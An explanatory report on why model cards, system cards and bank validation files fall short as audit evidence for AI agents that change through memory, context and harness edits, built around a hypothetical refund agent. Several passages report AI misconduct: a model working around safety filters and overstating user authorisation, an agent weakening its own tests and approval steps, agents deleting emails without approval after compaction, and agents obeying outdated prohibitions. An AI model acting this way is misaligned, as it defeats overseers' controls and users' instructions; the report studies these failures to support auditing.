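# Model cards and validation files as audit evidence for AI agents that change at runtime

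## What model cards and validation files say, and what an agent is

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a trained AI model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A validation file is the evidence an organisation keeps to show that independent reviewers tested a model and approved it for a stated use. The practice of keeping these files is most developed in banking. Auditors, regulators and customers use both kinds of document to judge whether a model is fit for its purpose.

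Model cards and validation files both describe a model as it was when tested. Companies now also put models inside agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps and act on what they read along the way. Much of what an agent reads did not exist when the model was tested. An auditor can therefore find every document about a model accurate and still be unable to explain something the agent did.

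### An invented example: the $450 refund

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to handle disputes over card payments. When a customer disputes a charge, the agent looks up the transaction, checks it against the bank's refund policy, and either refunds the customer or passes the case to a member of staff. The policy lets the agent refund up to $200 on its own. Before launch, the bank's reviewers tested the underlying model on 2,000 past disputes, found no serious errors, and approved it.

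Months later the agent opens a new dispute over a $450 charge. Its stored notes include one from an earlier run that reads "refund limit raised to $500", but nobody at the bank has raised the limit. The agent reads the note and pays the $450.

An auditor asks why. The model is identical to the one the reviewers approved. The approval papers are in order and the 2,000 test results are genuine, but the note does not appear in any of them.

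A *model* here is a computer program that turns an input into an output using numbers set during training, called *weights*. A *frozen model* is one whose weights no longer change after testing. The dispute agent's model is a large language model, which reads and writes text.

An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools. The dispute agent's tools are a transaction search and a payment function. The model produces only text, so it can't operate either tool alone. Software around it reads that text, runs the search or makes the payment, and returns the result to the model for the next step. This software is the *harness*, which consists of the prompts (standing instructions), tools, memory, permissions, and the loop that runs them.

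A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. At each step of a run, the harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text and data the model gets at that step. The dispute agent's context consists of the bank's instructions, the customer's letter, the transaction record and any stored notes. The notes are part of its *persistent memory*, the data that an agent stores in one run and reads in later ones. *Runtime material* is anything that enters the context or memory after the assessment and can affect what the agent does, including the false note and every customer's letter. The model's output depends on both its weights and its context, so new context can change the output even when the weights are frozen.

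In an *audit*, someone who did not build or operate the system examines evidence to judge whether the system followed the rules and who is accountable for what it did. *Auditability* means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to make that judgement. The auditor in the example has to explain one payment, which is a different task from assessing whether the model is good overall.

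### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card because developers were releasing models with very little information about how well they worked, or for whom. Its motivating example was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and such faults came to light only once the systems were in use. The proposed card is one to two pages long and has nine sections. The table shows what developers enter in each section, with entries from the paper's sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

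| Section | What the developer enters | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developers had in mind; uses out of scope | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Age, gender, race, skin type; camera and lens; lighting and humidity |
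| Metrics | Error measures and decision thresholds, with reasons | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | The test sets and why the developers chose them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, or at least the basic distributions | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals |
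| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice | No data on race or skin type |

The most important part of a model card is the breakdown of results by group. In the sample card, the detector wrongly marked older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups, and a single average would have hidden that difference.

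The factors section of a model card is the interesting one for an agent because it comes closest to describing the conditions of use. Mitchell and her co-authors ask developers to list the *foreseeable* factors that may change performance. People know from experience that poor lighting makes face detection worse, so lighting goes on the card. The dispute agent's own old notes would be on its card only if somebody had foreseen that they might affect its performance.

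Their other sample card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity, and it shows results for two versions side by side. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian"; version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that each release needs an updated card. According to the same card, the model took no account of a user's history, for privacy reasons. Unlike the dispute agent, which carries information over by design, it scored each comment independently, so the version number and the comment together determined the score.

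Developers of large language models now publish much longer documents, usually called *system cards*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. It reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. The agent tests include prompt injection, an attack that places hostile text disguised as an instruction in material the agent reads.

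The word "system" is partly justified. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which are filters that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states for each section which of the two it tested. Unless otherwise stated, the results come from the final snapshots of the models. When Anthropic repeated its harmful-request tests on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the site's prompt improved the results without any change to the weights. There is also some evidence from internal deployment, where monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised.

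All of this concerns Anthropic's own configurations. A bank that buys such a model adds its own prompt, tools and memory, which no developer's card could have covered (some researchers have proposed documents for whole agents instead). The cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is dated June 9. Two days later the company issued corrections, several of them about which configuration had produced a result. The card had labeled some figures with the wrong one of the two names and misstated the effort setting at which the model did best on one benchmark. By November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), three versions had come out in five months, and a card for one of them is not evidence about the others.

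### What a bank's validation file contains

A developer usually writes its own model card, so the card's accuracy depends on the developer's integrity, as Mitchell and colleagues conceded. Banks follow a stricter approach, and its classic statement is the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The guidance uses "model" in a narrower sense, to mean a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score or a loss forecast. Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused estimates.

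The guiding principle is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Reviewers need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence that their findings have consequences. Because incentives matter, validation generally falls to people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict. The full text of the guidance, which the OCC (2011) attached to its own bulletin, includes a test of influence that any auditor can apply. The auditor looks for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation, since a file of clean verdicts is weaker evidence if none of them led to a change.

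According to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026), validators in daily practice compare the specification with the software that implements it, test the boundaries, check the analysis of outcomes and write up findings. The bank's internal audit department then checks the validators' work.

Their work has three core elements. The first, *conceptual soundness*, concerns the model's design. Reviewers examine the evidence for each choice of method, data and assumption, and compare each choice with alternatives. They change inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply. For the dispute model, they might submit the same complaint with charges of $199, $200 and $201. They also test extreme inputs to find where the model fails. These tests should establish the range of inputs within which the bank can rely on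 the model.

*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which reviewers compare the model's forecasts with real outcomes from a period the developers did not use, and check whether the errors stay within the expected range. The 2,000 past disputes are evidence of roughly this kind. The OCC writes that the purpose of back-testing "is to test the model, not individual forecast values." A validator can therefore treat a single error as noise, but the auditor with the $450 refund has been sent to explain one.

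*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the model goes into use, and it makes a validation file less static than a model card. The bank checks that input data remain accurate, complete and suited to the model's purpose. It controls who can alter the code, logs every change and compares the model with other models. It also studies overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the output, because a high rate of them suggests that something is wrong with the model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks also reviewed each model at least once a year. A bank that carefully applied the rule about input data to the agent's stored notes might well have caught the false note. The 2011 text allows that reading, though it was plainly written with market data and loan records in mind.

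The file also contains reports and reference data. In validation reports, reviewers state which aspects they examined, what deficiencies they found and what limits they recommend. The documentation has to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model works and which assumptions it relies on. An inventory entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and the period for which the bank expects the model to remain valid. If the model comes from a vendor, the OCC wanted banks to obtain the vendor's test results and then validate their own use of the product. A developer's system card can therefore become part of the bank's file.

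On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the same three elements but is looser throughout. It sets no yearly interval and lets the timing of validation depend on the model and its purpose. In urgent cases, it allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the new text contains no enforceable standards, matters most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that assembles a validation file for a dispute agent is therefore applying the method voluntarily.

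### The claim both documents make

A model card and a validation file both state that a particular version gave particular results under particular test conditions. For the dispute agent, the claim would be that this version of the model, with the prompt used at launch, made no serious errors on 2,000 past disputes.

A clean record on the bank's 2,000 test cases is still compatible with a serious error rate of about 0.15%, which would mean as many as 150 serious errors a year if the agent handles 100,000 disputes. This calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and that the model makes serious errors at some true rate *p*. The chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this formula to show that twelve clean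 cases are compatible with an error rate of about 22%, and that it takes 299 to bring the figure down to 1%.

This is a respectable result, of the kind validation is meant to produce. However, near-copies of the same case don't count as independent, so if the 2,000 disputes were variations on 299 situations, the bound would be nearer 1%. The bound also applies to live work only if live cases resemble the test cases. The past disputes contained no notes from earlier runs, because there had been no earlier runs, so the test did not measure how the model performs when it reads such notes.

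### How complete the documents are in practice

People often don't fill these documents in properly, even for ordinary models. In the largest count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

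Of the model cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so a section that was counted may contain very little. When they sorted the sentences by topic, only 26.9% of the evaluation sections reported performance figures. Taken at face value, that is about one card in twenty-five, so an auditor checking how a particular version performed under particular conditions would rarely have found the results.

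People filled in the environmental impact section least often, and most seem to have skipped it. In 542 of the 639 cards that had this section, a model-building tool had inserted text automatically. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, taking about 40 minutes on each, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately. A detailed card may therefore attract users, but an auditor cannot use this result to judge whether a card is accurate.

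Those data are four years old, and newer figures look better on technical matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics and model architecture in over 90% of them. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how one might understand the model's reasons. The two studies differ too much in sampling and method to show whether documentation has improved, but both found that developers document how they built a model more often than where it fails.

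Even a complete card may not serve the people who want to hold a company to account. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI ethics, interviewed 19 people from law and civil society who work on the oversight of AI. Each chose a real, filled-in document, such as a model card or a system card, and commented aloud while reading it. Participants thought the documents valuable in principle, but raised four objections:

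- Developers write for other developers, and the people whom a model affects come second.
- Companies show off documents for their most presentable models and keep quiet about the risky ones. Several participants blamed lawyers, since a company that writes down a harmful use has admitted knowing about it.
- Everyone can agree on transparency, so it tends to replace measures that would change something.
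- Lists of limitations shift responsibility onto the user.

One attorney, reading a model card for face recognition, complained that it separated the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen". This legal objection is close to the problem with the refund. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and most of the participants were American. Any bias in the sample probably favours the companies, because the researchers worked at Microsoft and some of the people they approached refused to take part in industry-funded research.

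### Reward Reports: documents for systems that change

Researchers had described the mismatch between fixed documents and changing systems before language-model agents became common. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) drew on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They argued that issuing a new model card with every update is not enough, because a deployed system's effects keep changing and successive updates can undo earlier work to limit harm. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the developer changes the model behind it.

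Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that a model card does not separate. In *control feedback*, a system adjusts its actions to what it observes while the rule that governs it stays fixed. Their example is a language model choosing its next word from the conversation so far. In *behaviour feedback*, the rule itself changes, because the system learns from results or because its developers retrain it or rewrite its prompts. In *exogenous feedback*, the world around the system changes in response to it, as would happen if customers learned which complaints the dispute agent pays without question. The refund is a case of control feedback, because the weights stayed the same and the observation was new. Gilbert and colleagues recognized that a chatbot's model could be "technically static" in this way while nobody could specify its effects in advance.

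A Reward Report is a document that designers keep updating. It has six sections: basic details of the system, what it optimises for and why, which people and institutions it affects, how it works, how the designers evaluated it, and how they will maintain it. The maintenance section is new. In it, the designers commit to a schedule of reviews and name the events that trigger an early one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. They also keep a changelog of what they altered, when, and why. The report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, included questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make its designers take it offline, and who could veto its operation. The format also covers systems that use no reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later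 described Reward Reports as one example of documentation that continues after deployment. It argued for the wide scope in a similar way, saying that when a system takes in data from its surroundings in pursuit of a goal that designers have set, it is useful to think of its actions over time as reinforcement learning.

A Reward Report would have given the bank some of what it lacked. If the designers had named "any refund above $200" as a trigger, somebody would have had to add an entry about the payment. But a Reward Report tracks a deployed system over weeks and months, and the entry is written after the money has gone. To write it, the bank would still have to find out what the agent had read in that run.

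## What an agent takes in during a run

Most of what the dispute agent reads reaches it after the run begins. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop through which this happens in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and reports that the great majority of popular agents use the same loop.

At the start of a session, the agent has only its standing instructions and a description of each tool. When a user's message arrives, the harness adds it and sends everything to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness appends the reply and the tool's result, then sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

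In the refund case, the model's first input would lack the transaction record. The model would output a request for the record, and its second input would contain both the request and the record. It would then output a request for the payment. The model's input therefore comes to include its own earlier output as well as text from other sources, and a single message can trigger dozens of calls to the model.

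### Runtime material by source and duration

An item counts as runtime material for a given assessment only if it arrives after that assessment. The bank's reviewers tested the model with the launch prompt, so that prompt isn't runtime material, but a sentence that somebody adds to it in March is runtime material until the reviewers test the new version. The definition also requires that the item can affect what the agent does. This condition is deliberately broad. An item meets it if it could have made some action more or less likely, even if the agent did what it would have done anyway.

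| Source | Example for the dispute agent | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| User instructions | The customer's letter | One run |
| Retrieved documents | The refund policy as it stands that day | One step or one run |
| Tool results | The transaction record | One step or one run |
| Messages from other agents | A verdict from a fraud-checking agent | One run |
| Persistent memory | The note about a $500 limit | Across runs |
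| Instructions or skills the agent wrote itself | A saved procedure for duplicate charges | Across runs |
| Configuration changed mid-run | A new tool or an edited prompt | Until someone reverses it |

The model receives nearly everything in the table as text, along with the bank's own rules. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that the model can see such instructions but nothing enforces them. Enforcing them requires a check outside the model. The $450 refund went through because the $200 limit existed only as text. If the payment function had refused sums above the limit, the false note would have been harmless.

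The configuration row is hard to classify. A new tool's description enters the context, so it fits the definition. A wider permission inside the payment function may never appear in the context, and strictly speaking it changes the harness. Gertler and colleagues observe that harnesses change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools, within a run. In their example, an agent makes three changes that individually might not look like a loss of control. It first edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool.

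Some runtime material lasts for only a step or two because harnesses clear old tool results to save room. One set-up tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) kept roughly the latest 40,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of tool output and replaced older results with a placeholder. The rest of the context normally disappears when the session ends, unless the agent has saved it to memory.

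Runtime material gets into the weights only if somebody trains the model on it. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, turned users' interactions with its model Composer into a training signal and produced a new version every five hours.

### The action formula

The loop can be condensed into one line:

*aₜ* ~ P(*a* | *θ*, *H*, *Cₜ*)

The agent's action at step *t* is a random draw from the possible actions, and the weights, the harness and the context together set the probability of each.

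- *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, such as a tool request or a final answer. The sign ~ marks a random draw.
- *θ* (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- *H* is the harness. It assembles the context, sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and determines which of the model's requests take effect.
- *Cₜ* is the context at step *t*.

The context has a formula of its own:

*Cₜ* = build(*S*, *x*₁, *a*₁, *x*₂, *a*₂, …, *xₜ*, R(*Mₜ*))

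Here *S* is the standing instructions and tool descriptions, each *x* is the user message or tool result that arrived at that step, and each *a* is one of the model's earlier outputs. *Mₜ* is the memory at step *t*, and R(*Mₜ*) is the part the harness looks up. "Build" is the harness's procedure for combining these, which may shorten them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has nearly the same formula, but splits the context into the system prompt, retrieved memory and recent history.

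Suppose the model would pay a $450 claim 1% of the time without the false note and 90% of the time with it. (These numbers are invented.) *θ* and *H* are the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from R(*Mₜ*).

A model card specifies *θ* by naming a version, and it specifies the *H* and *Cₜ* of the developer's own tests as far as the developer describes them. The validation file adds the launch version of the bank's harness and the contexts of 2,000 past disputes. Neither document specifies later versions of *H*, the contents of *Mₜ* after launch, or any context absent from the tests. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) reviews the standard fields of a bank's model inventory and reaches a similar result. An agent's inputs include documents and replies that nobody could list at registration, and even its purpose can change if someone edits the prompt outside the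 bank's change-control process.

### How agent memory works

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. After each step the agent may update its store:

*Mₜ₊₁* = U(*Mₜ*, what happened at step *t*)

The update U can do more than add a line. It may summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete.

Du distinguishes four kinds of memory. Working memory is the current context, episodic memory records particular events, semantic memory holds general statements distilled from those events, and procedural memory holds reusable routines. Du's example is close to the bank's. An agent that handles returns might condense hundreds of requests into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement, and then load that rule for each new request. Du presents this as memory working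 well, but an auditor might see a policy that no employee wrote or approved. Du also concedes that the condensing step is fragile and hard to validate.

Stored text has no effect until the harness retrieves it. A common method converts each record into a list of numbers and returns the records most similar to the current query, which aren't always the most useful ones. The false note could go unread for months until a similar dispute came up.

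Who decides what to store also varies. Some harnesses follow fixed rules, such as deleting records after a set number of days. In others, the model chooses what to store using memory tools, or has been trained to manage the store. If the dispute agent's model chose to write "refund limit raised to $500", that was an action in an earlier run, based on that run's context, perhaps a customer's letter claiming that the limit was higher. Du warns that one bad write can contaminate many later steps. To explain this note, the auditor would have to go back to the run that produced it.

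### How frozen weights produce new behaviour

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a fact, a pattern or a task from its input while its weights stay the same. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model turns each token of the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. A component known as attention updates each vector with information from earlier tokens. With the note in the context, the vectors from which the model will choose its next word now carry something of "raised to $500".
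3. The next component multiplies these vectors by fixed weights. The weights are the same as ever, but the vectors are different, so the results are too.
4. The model repeats this through many layers and converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect is mathematically the same as a change of weights. Let *z* be the output of attention without the note, *d* the difference that the note makes to it, and *W* the table of weights that comes next. With the note, the model computes *W*(*z* + *d*). The smallest change to *W* that gives the same result without the note is

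Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*z*ᵀ / ‖*z*‖²

where *z*ᵀ is *z* written as a row and ‖*z*‖² is its squared length. To check this, multiply by *z*. Since *z*ᵀ*z* equals ‖*z*‖², (*W* + Δ*W*)*z* comes to *Wz* + *Wd*, which is what the model computed with the note. In a simplified model with suitably chosen weights, the change equals one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on the examples in the prompt. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the basic result to more realistic layers.

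The computer never makes this weight change. Δ*W* also depends on *z*, which differs from one position in the text to the next, so there is no single edited model to save and inspect. The equality holds even for a model with random, untrained weights, so by itself it can't explain why trained models use their input so well.

The dispute agent has "absorbed" the note in the sense that, while the note is in the context, the model behaves as a slightly different model would, but the model itself has not changed. A checksum of the weights (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) would be the same before and after the payment, and the effect stops once the note and anything derived from it leave the context. Legal definitions may not depend on whether the model itself has changed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reads the EU AI Act's phrase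 "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering both in-context learning and the build-up of memory.

### Four reasons why two runs differ

*Random variation* occurs when the weights, harness and context are the same but the action still differs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured it by giving six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on average and the inputs the models gave the tools scored 0.69. The differences in inputs were mostly harmless, but differences in the choice of tools were associated with failure. When the sequences were more consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less consistent.

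Most of this randomness is deliberate, because the software samples each word from the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature parameter to zero turns sampling off, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the output when two words are almost equally likely. In the 60,000 agent runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats of the same evaluation, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

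*Response to new input* changes only *Cₜ*. The agent treats two customers differently because their letters differ, and a new run starts without either letter. *Lasting change through memory* alters *M*, which changes the contexts of later runs. *Learning by weight updates* changes *θ* through training on experience, as with Composer.

An auditor with access to the agent could tell these apart by holding some terms fixed. If the agent acts differently when it repeats a step with the same context, the variation is random. If it pays much less often once the auditor removes the note, it was responding to the note. The auditor could also run a new dispute once with the stored memory and once with an empty store to see whether memory carries the effect forward, and use a checksum to detect any change in the weights.

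In practice, a chance difference between two runs leads to a difference in input. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. After diverging, the runs receive different tool results. If the agent records what it found, the difference persists after the run.

### Hard cases

Suppose the dispute agent retrieves a page about a merchant's bankruptcy and then handles the case as it would have without the page. The page is still runtime material because it could have affected what the agent did. It had no influence only if every action was exactly as probable with the page as without it, and one unchanged action can't establish that. For example, the page might have raised the chance of a payment from 1% to 20%, even though the run ended without one. A page's length can also affect the agent, because long inputs fill the limited context space sooner and make models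 reason less well, an effect engineers call context rot.

A note can also be true when the agent writes it and become false later. Say the bank really did raise the limit to $500 for December, the agent correctly noted this, and in January the bank went back to $200. A log of edits to the agent's memory would show the December note but nothing in January, when the note became wrong, because nothing in the agent changed that month. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a difficult form of this problem, in which a later observation makes an old memory invalid without explicitly contradicting it. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model was right 55.2% of the time. Models often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to act on it.

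When a run outgrows the context window, most harnesses remove text by asking a model to summarise the history and continue from the summary, a step known as *compaction*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The instruction to wait survived in only 25 of the summaries. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The gap is large, although the sessions were not fully independent, since they came from 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue" each.

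Salle and colleagues saw similar losses with stronger coding agents, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Of three rules against cheating, about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Both models are several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

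In the formula, compaction changes *Cₜ* through the build step. The summary is new text, so it counts as runtime material, but here it omits the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". According to Tirmazi and colleagues, agents often keep the full transcript in storage but work from the summary, because summarising a long history afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. They estimate about $13 and 26 minutes each time for a history of 800,000 tokens. An auditor who finds the instruction in the transcript could easily conclude that the model ignored it, when it was no longer in the model's input.

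Finally, the provider may replace the model without telling anyone. This changes *θ*, but the agent has learned nothing, since the new weights need not depend on its runs. The bank's memory store, the harness and the model's name all stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the public name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

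Ristea and Mavroudis also sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, even the names that include a date, which is supposed to fix the version. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code reflects, and a new one may mean only that the hardware or serving software changed. A bank therefore can't tell from the codes whether the weights changed.

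Outsiders can examine a model's behaviour for signs that it has been replaced. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in set situations with those a trusted copy chooses, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the word probabilities that some providers disclose, and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. A bank that runs the model on its own servers can check more easily by comparing checksums.

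## How much runtime material changes what an agent does

To establish that the false note caused the $450 refund, somebody would have to run the same model on the same dispute without the note. Researchers have done similar experiments, holding the model fixed and varying its memory, its context, its harness or the agents it works with. The effects on individual models range from undetectable to 96 percentage points.

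A bank that handles 100,000 disputes a year should care about a one-point rise in errors, but such a rise explains very little about any single refund. An auditor of one run needs to know how many failures would not have happened otherwise. Suppose failures occur at rate *p*₀ without some item and at rate *p*₁ with it. Among the failures that occur with the item present, the share that depended on it is at least

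(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

With the invented rates from the previous section, 1% without the note and 90% with it, at least about 99% of such payments depended on the note. With rates of 9% and 10%, the minimum would be only 10%. The true share can be higher, because the note may also prevent some failures, which reduces the difference between the two rates. The calculation is valid only if the note is the only difference between the two sets of runs.

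### Inherited memory

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests what happens when an agent inherits an outdated note. The agent starts with six one-line notes, each linked to the record behind it, and may open two records before it decides. One note reports that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and prohibits repeating it. A newer record withdraws the prohibition, which the agent would see if it followed the note's link. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

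The main run had 1,800 episodes and six models: Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents opened the record behind the prohibition in 20.1% of episodes, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the note, so they checked less often when the note looked settled. Where the prohibition was out of date, agents went against the current record in 116 of 150 episodes, but in just 5 when the harness replaced one of their two choices with the critical record.

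Nakayashiki then registered four more experiments before running them. One, with 900 episodes, interleaved the conditions and confirmed the result. Agents followed the current record in 24 of 150 episodes when they chose for themselves and in 145 of 150 when the harness opened the critical record for them, a difference of 80.7 percentage points. Another, with 600 episodes, tested a simple remedy by printing the date of the latest source record beside each note. Agents opened the critical record 4 points less often with the dates than without. The 95% interval runs from 11.3 points less to 3.3 points more, and Nakayashiki calls the result inconclusive.

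A one-sentence instruction did work in another of the four. When told to prefer notes that state a limit on an option they were considering, agents followed the current record in 150 of 150 episodes, up from 16. The test favoured this instruction, because the outdated limit applied to the option that tempted the agent. The problem also shrinks when agents can check most of the records. Agents allowed to open four of the six opened the critical one 88.7% of the time.

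This effect was large in the main run. Agents that opened the critical record on their own followed it in all 32 episodes, while the others made the right decision in 2 of 118. By the formula above, at least 96% of the wrong decisions depended on the unopened record, so an auditor could explain nearly all of them from a log of which records the agent opened. The remaining experiment repeated the comparison on ten more models, nine of them from developers new to the study, and gave the same result, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Results also varied between runs under the same model name. Sonnet 5 missed the critical record in 24% of episodes in the main run and 64% in a later one, for reasons Nakayashiki couldn't identify.

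The models are recent, but newer versions have since come out. The scenario is artificial, and nobody knows how often notes go out of date in real use. The agents also erred toward caution by obeying a prohibition that no longer applied. The dispute agent erred in the opposite direction, and the experiment did not include notes that wrongly grant permission.

Notes can also cause trouble even when they are all true. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first shows how easily a growing number of violations can be mistaken for an effect of memory. An email agent worked through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time. A copy with no memory also accumulated violations, because the emails themselves became more sensitive as the company failed.

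They therefore froze the memory at several stages of growth and asked the agent the same questions each time. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored item. In one case, a summary had merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Across eight memory designs and three office settings, such violations became more common as memory grew. Many of the questions had already produced failures in a pilot, so the rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. An auditor could still use the three-part test, which applies to one reply at a time.

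The effect may be small in ordinary banking work. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised the number of episodes with rule violations from 60 to 69 of 624 (9.6% to 11.1%). Eleven of those 69 episodes broke a rule only when the history was present, so an auditor who blamed the history for any one of the 69 would be right about one time in six. Two other episodes broke a rule only without the history.

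### Long contexts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after giving them something to do. In the debate and persuasion tests, four models discussed 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas with another model, three times each. In the reading and research tests, six models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing, or researching such topics online. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might.

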